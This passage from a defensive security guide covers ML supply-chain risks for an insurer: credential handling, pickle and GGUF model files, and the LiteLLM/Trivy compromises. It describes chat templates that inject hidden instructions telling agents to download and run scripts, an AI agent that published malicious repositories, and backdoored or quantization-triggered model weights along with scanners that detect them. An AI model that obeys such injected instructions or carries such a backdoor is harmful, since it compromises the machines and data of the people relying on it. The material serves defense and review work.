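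Some outside services offer only fixed keys. The team can at least keep these in the vault, where it can replace them in one place and see which jobs requested them. For agents, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* argues that a key should never enter the model's text, and that the vault should supply it only when the software around the model carries out a request. A planted instruction then can't make the model reveal the key, although it might still cause the agent to misuse the access the key provides.

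A vault is also a target, since it holds the keys to everything else. An intruder who controls a job's machine can request keys as that job for as long as it runs, so the rules about what each key can access matter as much as the vault itself.

### Limiting what each key can open

Under least privilege, the training job's key can read the cleaned claims and write to one folder for finished models. It can't read the raw export, change the labels or delete backups. To choose these permissions, the team can start with none and add each one when the job fails without it. This is tedious but more reliable than starting with broad access and guessing what is safe to remove. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, that exposed a single overly broad token. The token could run code on more than 3,000 customers' servers.

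The insurer should also keep development and production in separate cloud accounts, so that an administrator in one has no rights in the other. Data scientists need freedom to try new libraries and datasets, and some of what they download will be unsafe. An intruder who gets in that way shouldn't be able to reach the model that staff use or the live claims database. A finished model can move to production through a release process that checks its signature, so no data scientist needs write access there.

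Development is still a problem, because a team that trains on real claims has to keep them somewhere. The insurer could divide development into two areas. Engineers would test outside code and data in the first, which contains no real claims. The second would hold the claims and accept only code and data that had passed checks in the first. This division slows people down, so they will look for ways around it. A reviewer should therefore ask an engineer to show how a new dataset actually gets from one area to the other.

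On a shared cluster, the reviewer also needs to know what separates jobs from one another. Many clusters run jobs in containers, which share the host machine's operating system. Breaking out of one container often lets an intruder read the credentials of other jobs on the same machine. Virtual machines are harder to break out of but use more computing power, so the insurer could reserve them for jobs that handle outside data or run agents.

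### Restricting outgoing connections

Most training jobs need to reach only a few addresses, such as the data store, the vault and an internal copy of approved libraries, so the network can block everything else. This makes it harder for code hidden in a dataset to send the claims or a stolen key to the attacker.

Many cloud services can limit a key to requests from particular network addresses, and Microsoft's storage tokens have this option. With such a limit, a key that an engineer accidentally publishes on GitHub won't work from a stranger's computer.

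A job with blocked addresses may still be able to reach the internet through an internal service it is allowed to use, and this route won't appear in the job's own settings. The reviewer should follow each permitted connection to the next machine and see where that machine can connect. It also helps to run a harmless test program inside a job that tries to reach an outside address.

### Scanning code and practising replacement

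A scanner on each engineer's computer can check every commit for credentials and block any commit that contains them. Catching credentials before they are committed matters because GitHub and similar systems keep old versions of every file. If an engineer commits a key on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, anyone with access to the project can still find Monday's version. Once a key has left the engineer's computer, the safe response is to cancel it.

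Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format. They have more trouble with ordinary passwords and private keys, which GitGuardian linked to 35% of its critical incidents. The insurer should also scan notebooks, container images and chat messages, and accept that the scanner will miss some credentials. Somebody also has to deal with the findings. In the study of AI apps, fewer than one in five warnings about credentials in logs were correct, and people who see that many false alarms may dismiss real ones. Microsoft's scanner found the link that Wiz later reported, but the warning was dismissed, so a reviewer should check a sample of dismissed warnings.

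The remaining precaution is for the team to practise replacing keys before a leak forces it to. Several times a year, the insurer can pick a key, pretend it has leaked and time how long staff take to find every program that uses it, issue a new one and cancel the old one. The first attempt will probably break something, but it is better to discover a forgotten program during a drill than during an attack. The drill ends when somebody tries the old key and it fails. GitGuardian found exposed collections of container images whose owners had closed public access but left some of the credentials inside working, so anyone who had already copied the images could still use those credentials.

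## What can go wrong with a model downloaded from elsewhere?

Some model files contain code, so an engineer at the insurer who loads a downloaded model can end up running an attacker's program with the engineer's own access. The attacker then doesn't need to steal a key. The model may also be an imitation of a well-known one, or its weights may contain a backdoor. These dangers need separate checks, because scanning a file for code can't reveal a backdoor in the weights, and the right publisher's signature doesn't protect against poisoned data that the publisher unknowingly used in training.

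### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding a Python object, which Python follows in order when somebody loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three types. Some import a function from a library on the machine, some call a function with values stored in the file, and some alter an existing object.

Harmless model files also need instructions that import and call functions. A typical file imports the function that builds a table of weights and calls it with the table's dimensions. An attacker can instead make the file import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with any command they choose. That command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

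Safer formats exist, but many developers still use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (a repository holds one model's files) created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files, so an organisation that refuses every pickle file cannot use some models from reputable makers.

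A middle course is to load the file in a restricted mode that permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has done this by default since version 2.6. But some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a research tool that works in a similar way, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. An engineer whose model fails to load in PyTorch can turn the restriction off with one setting, so a reviewer should search the project's code for places where it has been turned off.

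### Code and templates that come with a model

Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers put extra Python files in the repository, and a settings file points the loader to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, runs these files only if the engineer switches on the option "trust_remote_code". Loading the model then runs the publisher's code, even if the weights are in a safe format.

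The option does not provide complete protection. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in another Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, covered a similar problem the month before.

A repository for a chat model usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, for instance by marking where the user's message begins. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that common programs run templates in a restricted engine, which blocks the usual ways of reaching the operating system. But a template can still add text that never appears in the chat window, so an attacker can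 use it to give the model an instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase.

Pillar Security, a security company, demonstrated this in July 2025. A malicious template affects the user in much the same way as a backdoor in the weights, but it is far easier to find because anyone can open the template and read it.

### What weights-only formats prevent

A safetensors file contains a list of the model's tables of weights, followed by the numbers in them. It has no instructions for the loader to follow, so an attacker can't give it code that runs on loading, as they can with a pickle file. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly, which stops an attacker from hiding a program at the end.

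GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, is also safer than pickle but doesn't have that second protection. The start of a GGUF file lists where each table of weights is, and programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those parts. An attacker can therefore add a program after the last table without changing how the model works. The program does nothing until somebody extracts and runs it.

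Even safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can contain a malicious template or Python file, and the weights can belong to the wrong model or contain a backdoor. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that somebody still has to distribute the model's design, any custom parts and the code that prepares its input, so users have to trust those instead.

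The software that loads a model can have faults too. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras, another machine-learning library, that let a model file run code even when it was in Keras's supposedly safe format and safe mode was on. Hugging Face added rules to detect files that used the flaw, but weeks later other scanners on the site still didn't flag them.

### Five malicious models in November 2026

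On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads.

An account called Mir2k published two GGUF models on Hugging Face with a Windows trojan stored after the weights in each file. It uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then changed the templates on 26 November so that the models began every answer with a command. If a user ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the trojan can read saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

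The other three came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of GGUF repositories in the scan as 226,310. The rate among them is therefore

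5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.0022%, or about 1 in 45,000

This count is a minimum, because a scan finds only what its software can recognise. Malspark's software read 572,184 templates without running them and looked for data hidden in GGUF files. It could have missed a template whose instruction used unfamiliar wording, and it wasn't built to find backdoors in weights. It also couldn't count models that Hugging Face had already removed.

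The average is also a poor estimate of any one user's risk. All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had altered them to stop refusing requests. An engineer who tries such models from unknown accounts runs a much higher risk than one who downloads only from the original makers.

The 2,428 downloads aren't a count of victims either, although the title of Düzgün's article treats them as one. One person can download a model several times, and the article itself says that fewer users may have been affected. Loading a Mir2k model infected the computer only if the user also ran the command. Anyone who downloaded the model before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that triggered it. The timdedid models worked only if an agent followed the instruction and had permission to run commands. KIberblick says that nobody knows how many machines were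 infected.

The download count, which Faisal reports reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, also leaves out some copies. KIberblick found one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads and was still available on 29 November. If a company downloads a model once and copies it to 50 machines, Hugging Face may record only one download.

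### Thirteen repositories from an AI agent

Two days before Malspark's scan, the software security company JFrog reported 13 malicious repositories that an AI agent had apparently published. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The agent, called ARTEX, is built to attack computer systems and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

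Only two of the 13 repositories were finished traps. Nine held malformed test files, and the other two, judging by their names, appear to have been for storing stolen data. The first trap posed as a version of Meta's Llama model. Its settings file directed the loader to Python files that collected credentials, and two pickle files contained the same code in case the engineer used those instead. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's credentials, including its database password.

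The account then changed its name and, about five hours after the first trap, published a second that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle file for scanners to examine. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The stolen data went to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A list of approved internet addresses wouldn't have stopped this at a company that allows connections to Hugging Face for downloads. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to the site from machines that load models, while still allowing downloads.

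### How often scanners are wrong

Scanners for pickle files mostly check which functions a file imports. This causes errors in both directions, because harmless and malicious files can import the same function, and an attacker can disguise an import. Qin and colleagues tested three widely used scanners on 706 harmless files that they had checked by hand:

| Scanner | Share of all test files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged, among those scanned |
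|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The test also included nine attacks. Seven packaged the harmful instructions in a way that the machine-learning library could read but none of the three scanners could. The other two disguised the import. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing wrong, Fickling couldn't read them, and PickleScan flagged them. Hugging Face uses PickleScan and had labelled 21 of the popular files "unsafe", but all 21 were harmless.

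The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then has a language model judge what the instructions are for. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but malicious files are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If five of 10,000 pickle files were malicious, DITTO would flag those five and about 70 harmless files, while PickleScan would flag about 2,500 harmless files. An attacker can also download a public scanner and adjust a file until it passes.

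Digregorio and colleagues instead watch what a model does to the computer while it loads, answers and trains. Ordinary models do much the same few things, such as reading their own files, so an attempt to start another program stands out. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research, the team found no missed attacks and no false alarms. The method covers only attacks on the computer, so it can't detect a backdoor that changes the model's answers. It probably wouldn't have caught the Mir2k models either, because they only printed a command for the user to run.

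Scanning delays and file size limits leave further gaps. In March 2026, a researcher found a fake Qwen2 model that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the model had been online for three days and that every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not finished. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also did not flag the five November models, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

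### Flagged models in other people's software

A warning on a model's page doesn't reach everyone who already uses the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched elsewhere for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 419 new models from flagged ones and used flagged models in 1,239 public apps.

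One small sentiment analysis model appeared in 449 of the GitHub repositories. Of 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

A flagged model may be harmless. The model with the most mentions was a test file that Hugging Face made for its own use. Protect AI also makes ModelScan, which wrongly flagged all 21 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' study, so its list may include many false alarms. The figures are better evidence of how far a model spreads than of how many projects are in danger. If one of these models turned out to be malicious, removing it from Hugging Face would leave all the copies in place.

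### Imitations and reused names

On 7 May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. It also contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows, as HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports.

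The repository's page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that somebody had inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of who published a repository, and a sudden surge may even be a warning sign.

Attackers can also prepare for models that don't exist yet. Mir2k created 12 empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, apparently hoping that people would search for the next Qwen model as soon as they heard of it.

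An account name is weak evidence too, because it can pass to a new owner. Suppose the insurer's code downloads a model from "smith-lab/claims-reader" every time it starts. If Smith Lab closes its account and the website lets somebody else register the name, the new owner can put a different model at the same address, and the insurer's code would download it without any error. An attacker can also change names to get around a list of blocked accounts. The account in the JFrog case changed its name within hours, so a list of blocked names would have missed its second model.

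File size is a quick check for crude imitations:

expected size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each should take up about 3 GB. The file in the fake Qwen2 repository was 10.2 KB, enough for about 5,000 parameters. A more careful imitator can include real weights, as Mir2k did.

### Fixed versions, hashes and signatures

If the insurer's code specifies a particular commit on Hugging Face, it keeps downloading the same files even after the publisher changes them. If it specifies only the model, it may download the newest version. An engineer who had pinned the code to the Mir2k version of 24 November would have avoided the template that triggered the attack two days later, but would still have had the trojan on disk.

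A recorded hash lets the insurer check that every machine has the approved file. It can also expose a known malicious file under another name, which is how KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama.

A signature adds evidence of who published the model. NVIDIA signs its models, but many publishers don't. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no checks of where a model came from in any of them. Some of the organisations behind these files may check models elsewhere, such as in an internal store, where the researchers couldn't see it. Projects that use flagged models may also be less careful than average.

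### An internal registry and an AIBOM

An internal registry is a store of models that the organisation has approved. The insurer's training and production machines can load models only from there, so an engineer can't bring in a new one by changing a name in the code. The registry also protects the insurer if a publisher deletes or replaces a model. It needs strict limits on who can add files, since every machine will load any model it contains.

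An AIBOM (AI bill of materials) records what each approved model consists of. For the insurer's claims sorter, it would list:

- the original model, its publisher, commit and licence
- the hash of every file, including the chat template and any Python files
- the model from which the publisher made it, if there was one
- the version of the 20,000 claims and the settings used for fine-tuning
- the systems that use the finished model, and who approved it

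When somebody reports a malicious model, the insurer can search these records for its hash and for any models fine-tuned from it. Without the records, staff have to search every laptop and server.

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing a program's components, both have fields for models and datasets, but publishers often don't supply the information to fill them in. Only 22.2% of the flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study had a parent model listed. Some of the others had no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, but for the rest an AIBOM would be missing the model's history. An AIBOM is also only as accurate as the information entered in it, so if a publisher gives the wrong parent, the insurer will record that error.

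### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Even a signed safetensors file from a known publisher may contain a backdoor. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, as in the experiments described earlier, or altered the weights before the publisher signed them. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-word triggers, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which might look like an ordinary answer.

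The insurer's usual test is even less likely to help. If a trigger would occur by chance in one claim in a million, a test on 2,000 claims has about a 0.2% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the resulting mistake would look like the 100 or so others that a model makes when it normally sorts 95% of claims correctly.

Fine-tuning on clean claims may weaken a backdoor, but it is not a reliable defense. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment survived later training on clean data.

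Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after conversion to compressed GGUF files, by exploiting the small rounding errors that compression introduces. The insurer therefore has to test the exact file it plans to use, because a good result for the original doesn't show that a compressed copy is safe.

### Methods for finding backdoors

The most promising detectors look for side effects of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and tries them as possible triggers. It then checks whether a fragment makes the model's output unusually predictable or draws the model's internal attention away from the rest of the prompt.

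The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for a method that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But the scanner missed about one backdoored model in eight, and 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no false alarms among 13 models. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so the insurer couldn't use it on a model it can access only through an API.

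BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If an attacker trained a model to give a particular sentence, the model tends to complete it once given the first word. BAIT tries many possible first words and looks for a continuation that the model produces with suspiciously high confidence.

Both methods work best when the backdoor produces a fixed piece of text. The insurer's sorter answers with one of three categories, and a backdoor might only change "investigator" to "routine". A scan would have no long planted sentence to find, and a clean model often answers "routine" too. So a scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence that this model is clean than it would be for a chatbot.

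The insurer can reduce the possible damage without finding the backdoor. It can have a second model, from an unrelated publisher, also sort the most expensive claims, and send any claim the two models sort differently to a person. This check runs on live claims, so it can catch a trigger that never appeared in the tests. It fails if both models share the backdoor, for instance because the insurer fine-tuned both on the same poisoned claims.

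### An intake procedure for the insurer's model

The insurer wants an open-weight language model to fine-tune on its claims. One engineer carries out these steps and a colleague checks the evidence.

1. The engineer starts from the model maker's own website and follows its link to the repository. If only a third party offers a suitable version, the engineer records who made it, how they made it and how long their account has existed. Downloads and likes don't count as evidence.

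2. Before downloading anything, the engineer reads the list of files. The insurer prefers safetensors. If the model needs its own Python files, a second engineer has to read them first, and if nobody has time to do that, the insurer chooses another model.

3. The engineer writes down the commit and downloads that exact version to a quarantine machine that holds no claims and no credentials. A program calculates the hash of every file and checks the publisher's signature. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the engineer looks for published hashes on a separate website and records it if there are none.

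4. The engineer inspects the files without loading them. This includes comparing their size with the number of parameters, running two different scanners and reading the chat template for instructions that have nothing to do with formatting. If the file is in GGUF format, the engineer also checks for data after the last table of weights. Malspark has published a free tool for this, but KIberblick advises reading its code before use and running it in isolation, since it is only days old.

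5. If a check fails, the engineer stops and tells the security team. Nobody opens the file again, and nobody deletes it until the team has decided whether it needs the file as evidence.

6. If the checks pass, the engineer starts a new virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or shared folders. On this machine, the engineer loads the model with the restricted settings on, asks it some questions and fine-tunes it briefly on invented claims, since malicious code may wait for any of these stages. Monitoring software records which files the model's process opens, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. An attempt to open a command window or contact a website is a reason to stop.

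7. The engineer reads the model's answers for commands or links that nobody requested, and runs a backdoor scanner if one supports the model. A quiet run isn't proof of safety. The Mir2k trojan, for example, checks whether it is on a virtual machine before it continues.

8. The colleague compares the record with the files, signs them and copies them to the registry with their AIBOM. The engineer then deletes the virtual machine. Any new version of the model, including one that changes only the chat template, goes back to step 1.

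## How do attackers get in through libraries and build tools?

The programs that train and serve a model also come mostly from outside the organisation. A library is ready-made code that other programs use. If the insurer's team writes a program that uses LiteLLM, a library for sending requests to many language models, LiteLLM is a direct dependency. LiteLLM relies on other libraries, which rely on still more, and all of these are indirect dependencies. A team might choose 15 libraries and end up installing 200.

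Python's installer, pip, downloads libraries from PyPI, the main public collection. Unless the team specifies an exact version of a library, pip usually installs the newest version that the project's rules allow. A malicious release can therefore reach a company without anyone there deciding to update. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions that appeared in March 2026.

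Many of these installations happen on build servers, which automatically install libraries, test code and publish the finished program. Build servers routinely run other people's code and often hold the keys for publishing new versions. An attacker who steals a library's publishing key can send malware to everyone who uses the library. Some of those users publish software themselves, and the attacker can steal their keys to spread the malware further.

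### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used to check its own code. The maintainers' account in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) and later investigations give this sequence:

1. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a powerful access token.
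2. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials after 1 March, but not all at once. Aqua's explanation, in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, is that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new ones.
3. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code.
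4. LiteLLM's build system installed the malicious scanner, which took the project's PyPI publishing key.
5. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.
6. The new versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from machines that installed them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

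LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All steps of the build shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing keys, and the build installed Trivy without specifying a version. Trivy, a scanner, needed access to the code it checked, but not to the key used to publish the finished library.

The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program used a particular part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so having the library installed was enough. The malware itself started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the computer crashed. The crash led to the malware's discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how this happened to one of its engineers, whose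 code editor plug-in installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency.

The attackers tried to hide the warnings. Someone used the owner's account to close the public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and bots filled it with comments. A project's own page is therefore a poor place to check whether an attack is real while it is still happening.

### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) lists the quarantine time as 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload.

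PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download count fits the longer period. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions:

- 1,700 × 40 minutes = 68,000 installations
- 1,700 × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000 installations

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. That is far more than normal traffic for 40 minutes but about 46% of normal traffic for 152 minutes, which is plausible if nearly half of users don't specify a version. FutureSearch's count of 47,000 downloads could also be right for the first 46 minutes. As with the malicious models, neither count measures how many machines were infected.

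LiteLLM advises checking everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, so a team can check its own records without settling the dispute.

### How many organisations the attack exposed

In August, the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar published *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis of files that the attackers had apparently copied from build systems. It counts more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations and analyses in detail the 2,188 with enough identifying information. For 56% of those 2,188, it rates the match between files and organisation as high confidence. Even a high-confidence match shows only whose system a file came from, not that anyone used a stolen credential.

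Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 first appear in the data before 24 March, so SOCRadar claims that 95% of affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy version came out, so these 2,085 organisations almost certainly lost data through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar's headline is misleading because it counts them as victims of the LiteLLM attack.

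The other 103 organisations first appear on 24 March, and some of those may also have lost data through Trivy. The number exposed through LiteLLM could also be higher than 103, because some of the earlier victims may have installed it too, and data from build systems could miss an infected laptop like the one at FutureSearch. The dataset therefore can't show how many organisations LiteLLM exposed, but it does show that a company could have searched only for LiteLLM, found nothing, and still have lost its keys through Trivy.

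### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build, replaced its long-lived PyPI key and began signing its container images. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a key that somebody had accidentally put in a public GitHub project in May. The team noticed the mistake and decided to cancel the key, but nobody did.

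On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter an experimental tool for running AI agents. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used it to collect more credentials, including tokens from two engineers, and then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious project. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

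A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

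The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the container images were available for almost an hour longer because the team had to wake the people who could remove them.

The 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library with 80 million monthly downloads, also went through automated builds on GitHub, but it began with script injection, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*. In script injection, an outsider hides a command in text that the build server processes, such as the title of a proposed change, and doesn't need a stolen key to start.

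### Look-alike and invented package names

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package instead of a malicious update to an old one. People create 700 to 800 new projects on the site every day, and attackers often choose names that resemble those of popular libraries. An engineer who types "litelm" instead of "litellm" could install an attacker's package.

Coding models create a similar opening when they recommend a library that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten attempts, so an attacker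 could identify names worth registering.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rate for current models may be very different. An agent can now check that a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. The insurer can instead require a person to approve each library the company hasn't used before, after following a link to it from the developer's own website.

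### Training and serving software open to the internet

Attackers can get in without a malicious update if the software is already open to strangers. LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server that holds a company's keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

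Anyone who finds such a gateway can use the company's paid models. Wiz looked for ways an intruder could do worse and found two flaws. One let a visitor open a session with any made-up token, which Wiz confirmed on hundreds of gateways. The other, in a feature for writing custom safety filters, let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine. An intruder could then steal the machine's cloud credentials and move on to other systems.

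Wiz's scan covered only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, so its rate doesn't apply to those inside company networks. Training software can have the same weakness. For years, Ray, a popular tool for spreading training across many machines, had no login of its own because its makers expected companies to run it on a private network. If a cluster was exposed to the internet, a stranger could submit jobs to it. A reviewer can test for this by trying to reach each service from outside the company without a key.

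### Exact versions with hashes

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every library a program needs, including indirect dependencies. The installer ignores newer versions and rejects any file that doesn't match the listed hash. A lock file would have protected LiteLLM's users in both attacks, as long as they didn't update it while the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected by the March attack because it specified exact versions.

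The same precaution could have protected LiteLLM from the malicious Trivy version. It works for GitHub add-ons only if the project specifies a commit, because attackers can move a version label to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. PyPI also warns that the common command "pip freeze" records versions but no hashes.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file was safe to begin with. The lock file would have recorded the malicious version's hash if an engineer at the insurer had updated it at noon on 24 March.

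### Waiting periods and internal mirrors

Installers can also refuse releases less than, say, three days old. PyPI recommends this, and the installers uv and pip both support it. A three-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI removed each within hours.

Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to use new releases, because researchers scan releases without using them. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public record of both attacks, shows that an automated OpenSSF project reported version 1.82.8 as malicious at 11:15 UTC, 23 minutes after its upload. However, the same record includes an entry from Amazon's scanner that found nothing wrong with version 1.107.0, eight days after the October attack. Some discoveries may also depend on people using a release, since FutureSearch noticed the March attack only when a computer crashed. A waiting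 period doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait.

An internal mirror does for libraries what the internal registry does for models. It lets the insurer enforce the waiting period in one place, even if an engineer working in a notebook forgets it. But some mirrors fetch whatever a user requests and keep a copy. In March, such a mirror would have delivered the malicious versions, and it might have kept serving its copies after PyPI deleted the originals.

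The insurer can also use fewer libraries. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using that library.

### Publishing without long-lived keys

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets projects publish without a stored key. The build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives a short-lived key, much as the insurer's training job gets one from its vault. If LiteLLM had used this in March, its build environment wouldn't have contained a long-lived PyPI key for the scanner to steal. LiteLLM would still have needed to run the scanner separately from the publishing step, because otherwise the scanner might have requested a temporary key itself.

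With control of the accounts that start and approve a release, the attacker in October could have the official build system publish the malware without a PyPI key. The insurer therefore also has to protect the accounts that can change its release process. LiteLLM's physical device was good protection for this, provided no single owner account could switch it off.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a file. In March, the two malicious versions of LiteLLM had no matching release on GitHub because the attackers had uploaded them directly. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, treats this mismatch as the main warning sign. If LiteLLM had published provenance for every release, and a user's installer had required it, the installer would have refused both versions. After the attack, LiteLLM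 planned to add provenance.

In October, LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malware, so a user who checked only who had signed the release would have accepted it. Comparing the package with the source code would have been more useful, because the package contained three files that weren't in the public code for that version, including one that ran whenever Python started. This takes more effort than checking a signature, especially for libraries that contain compiled code, but the insurer could do it only for the few libraries that run next to its most valuable keys.

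### Builds without production secrets

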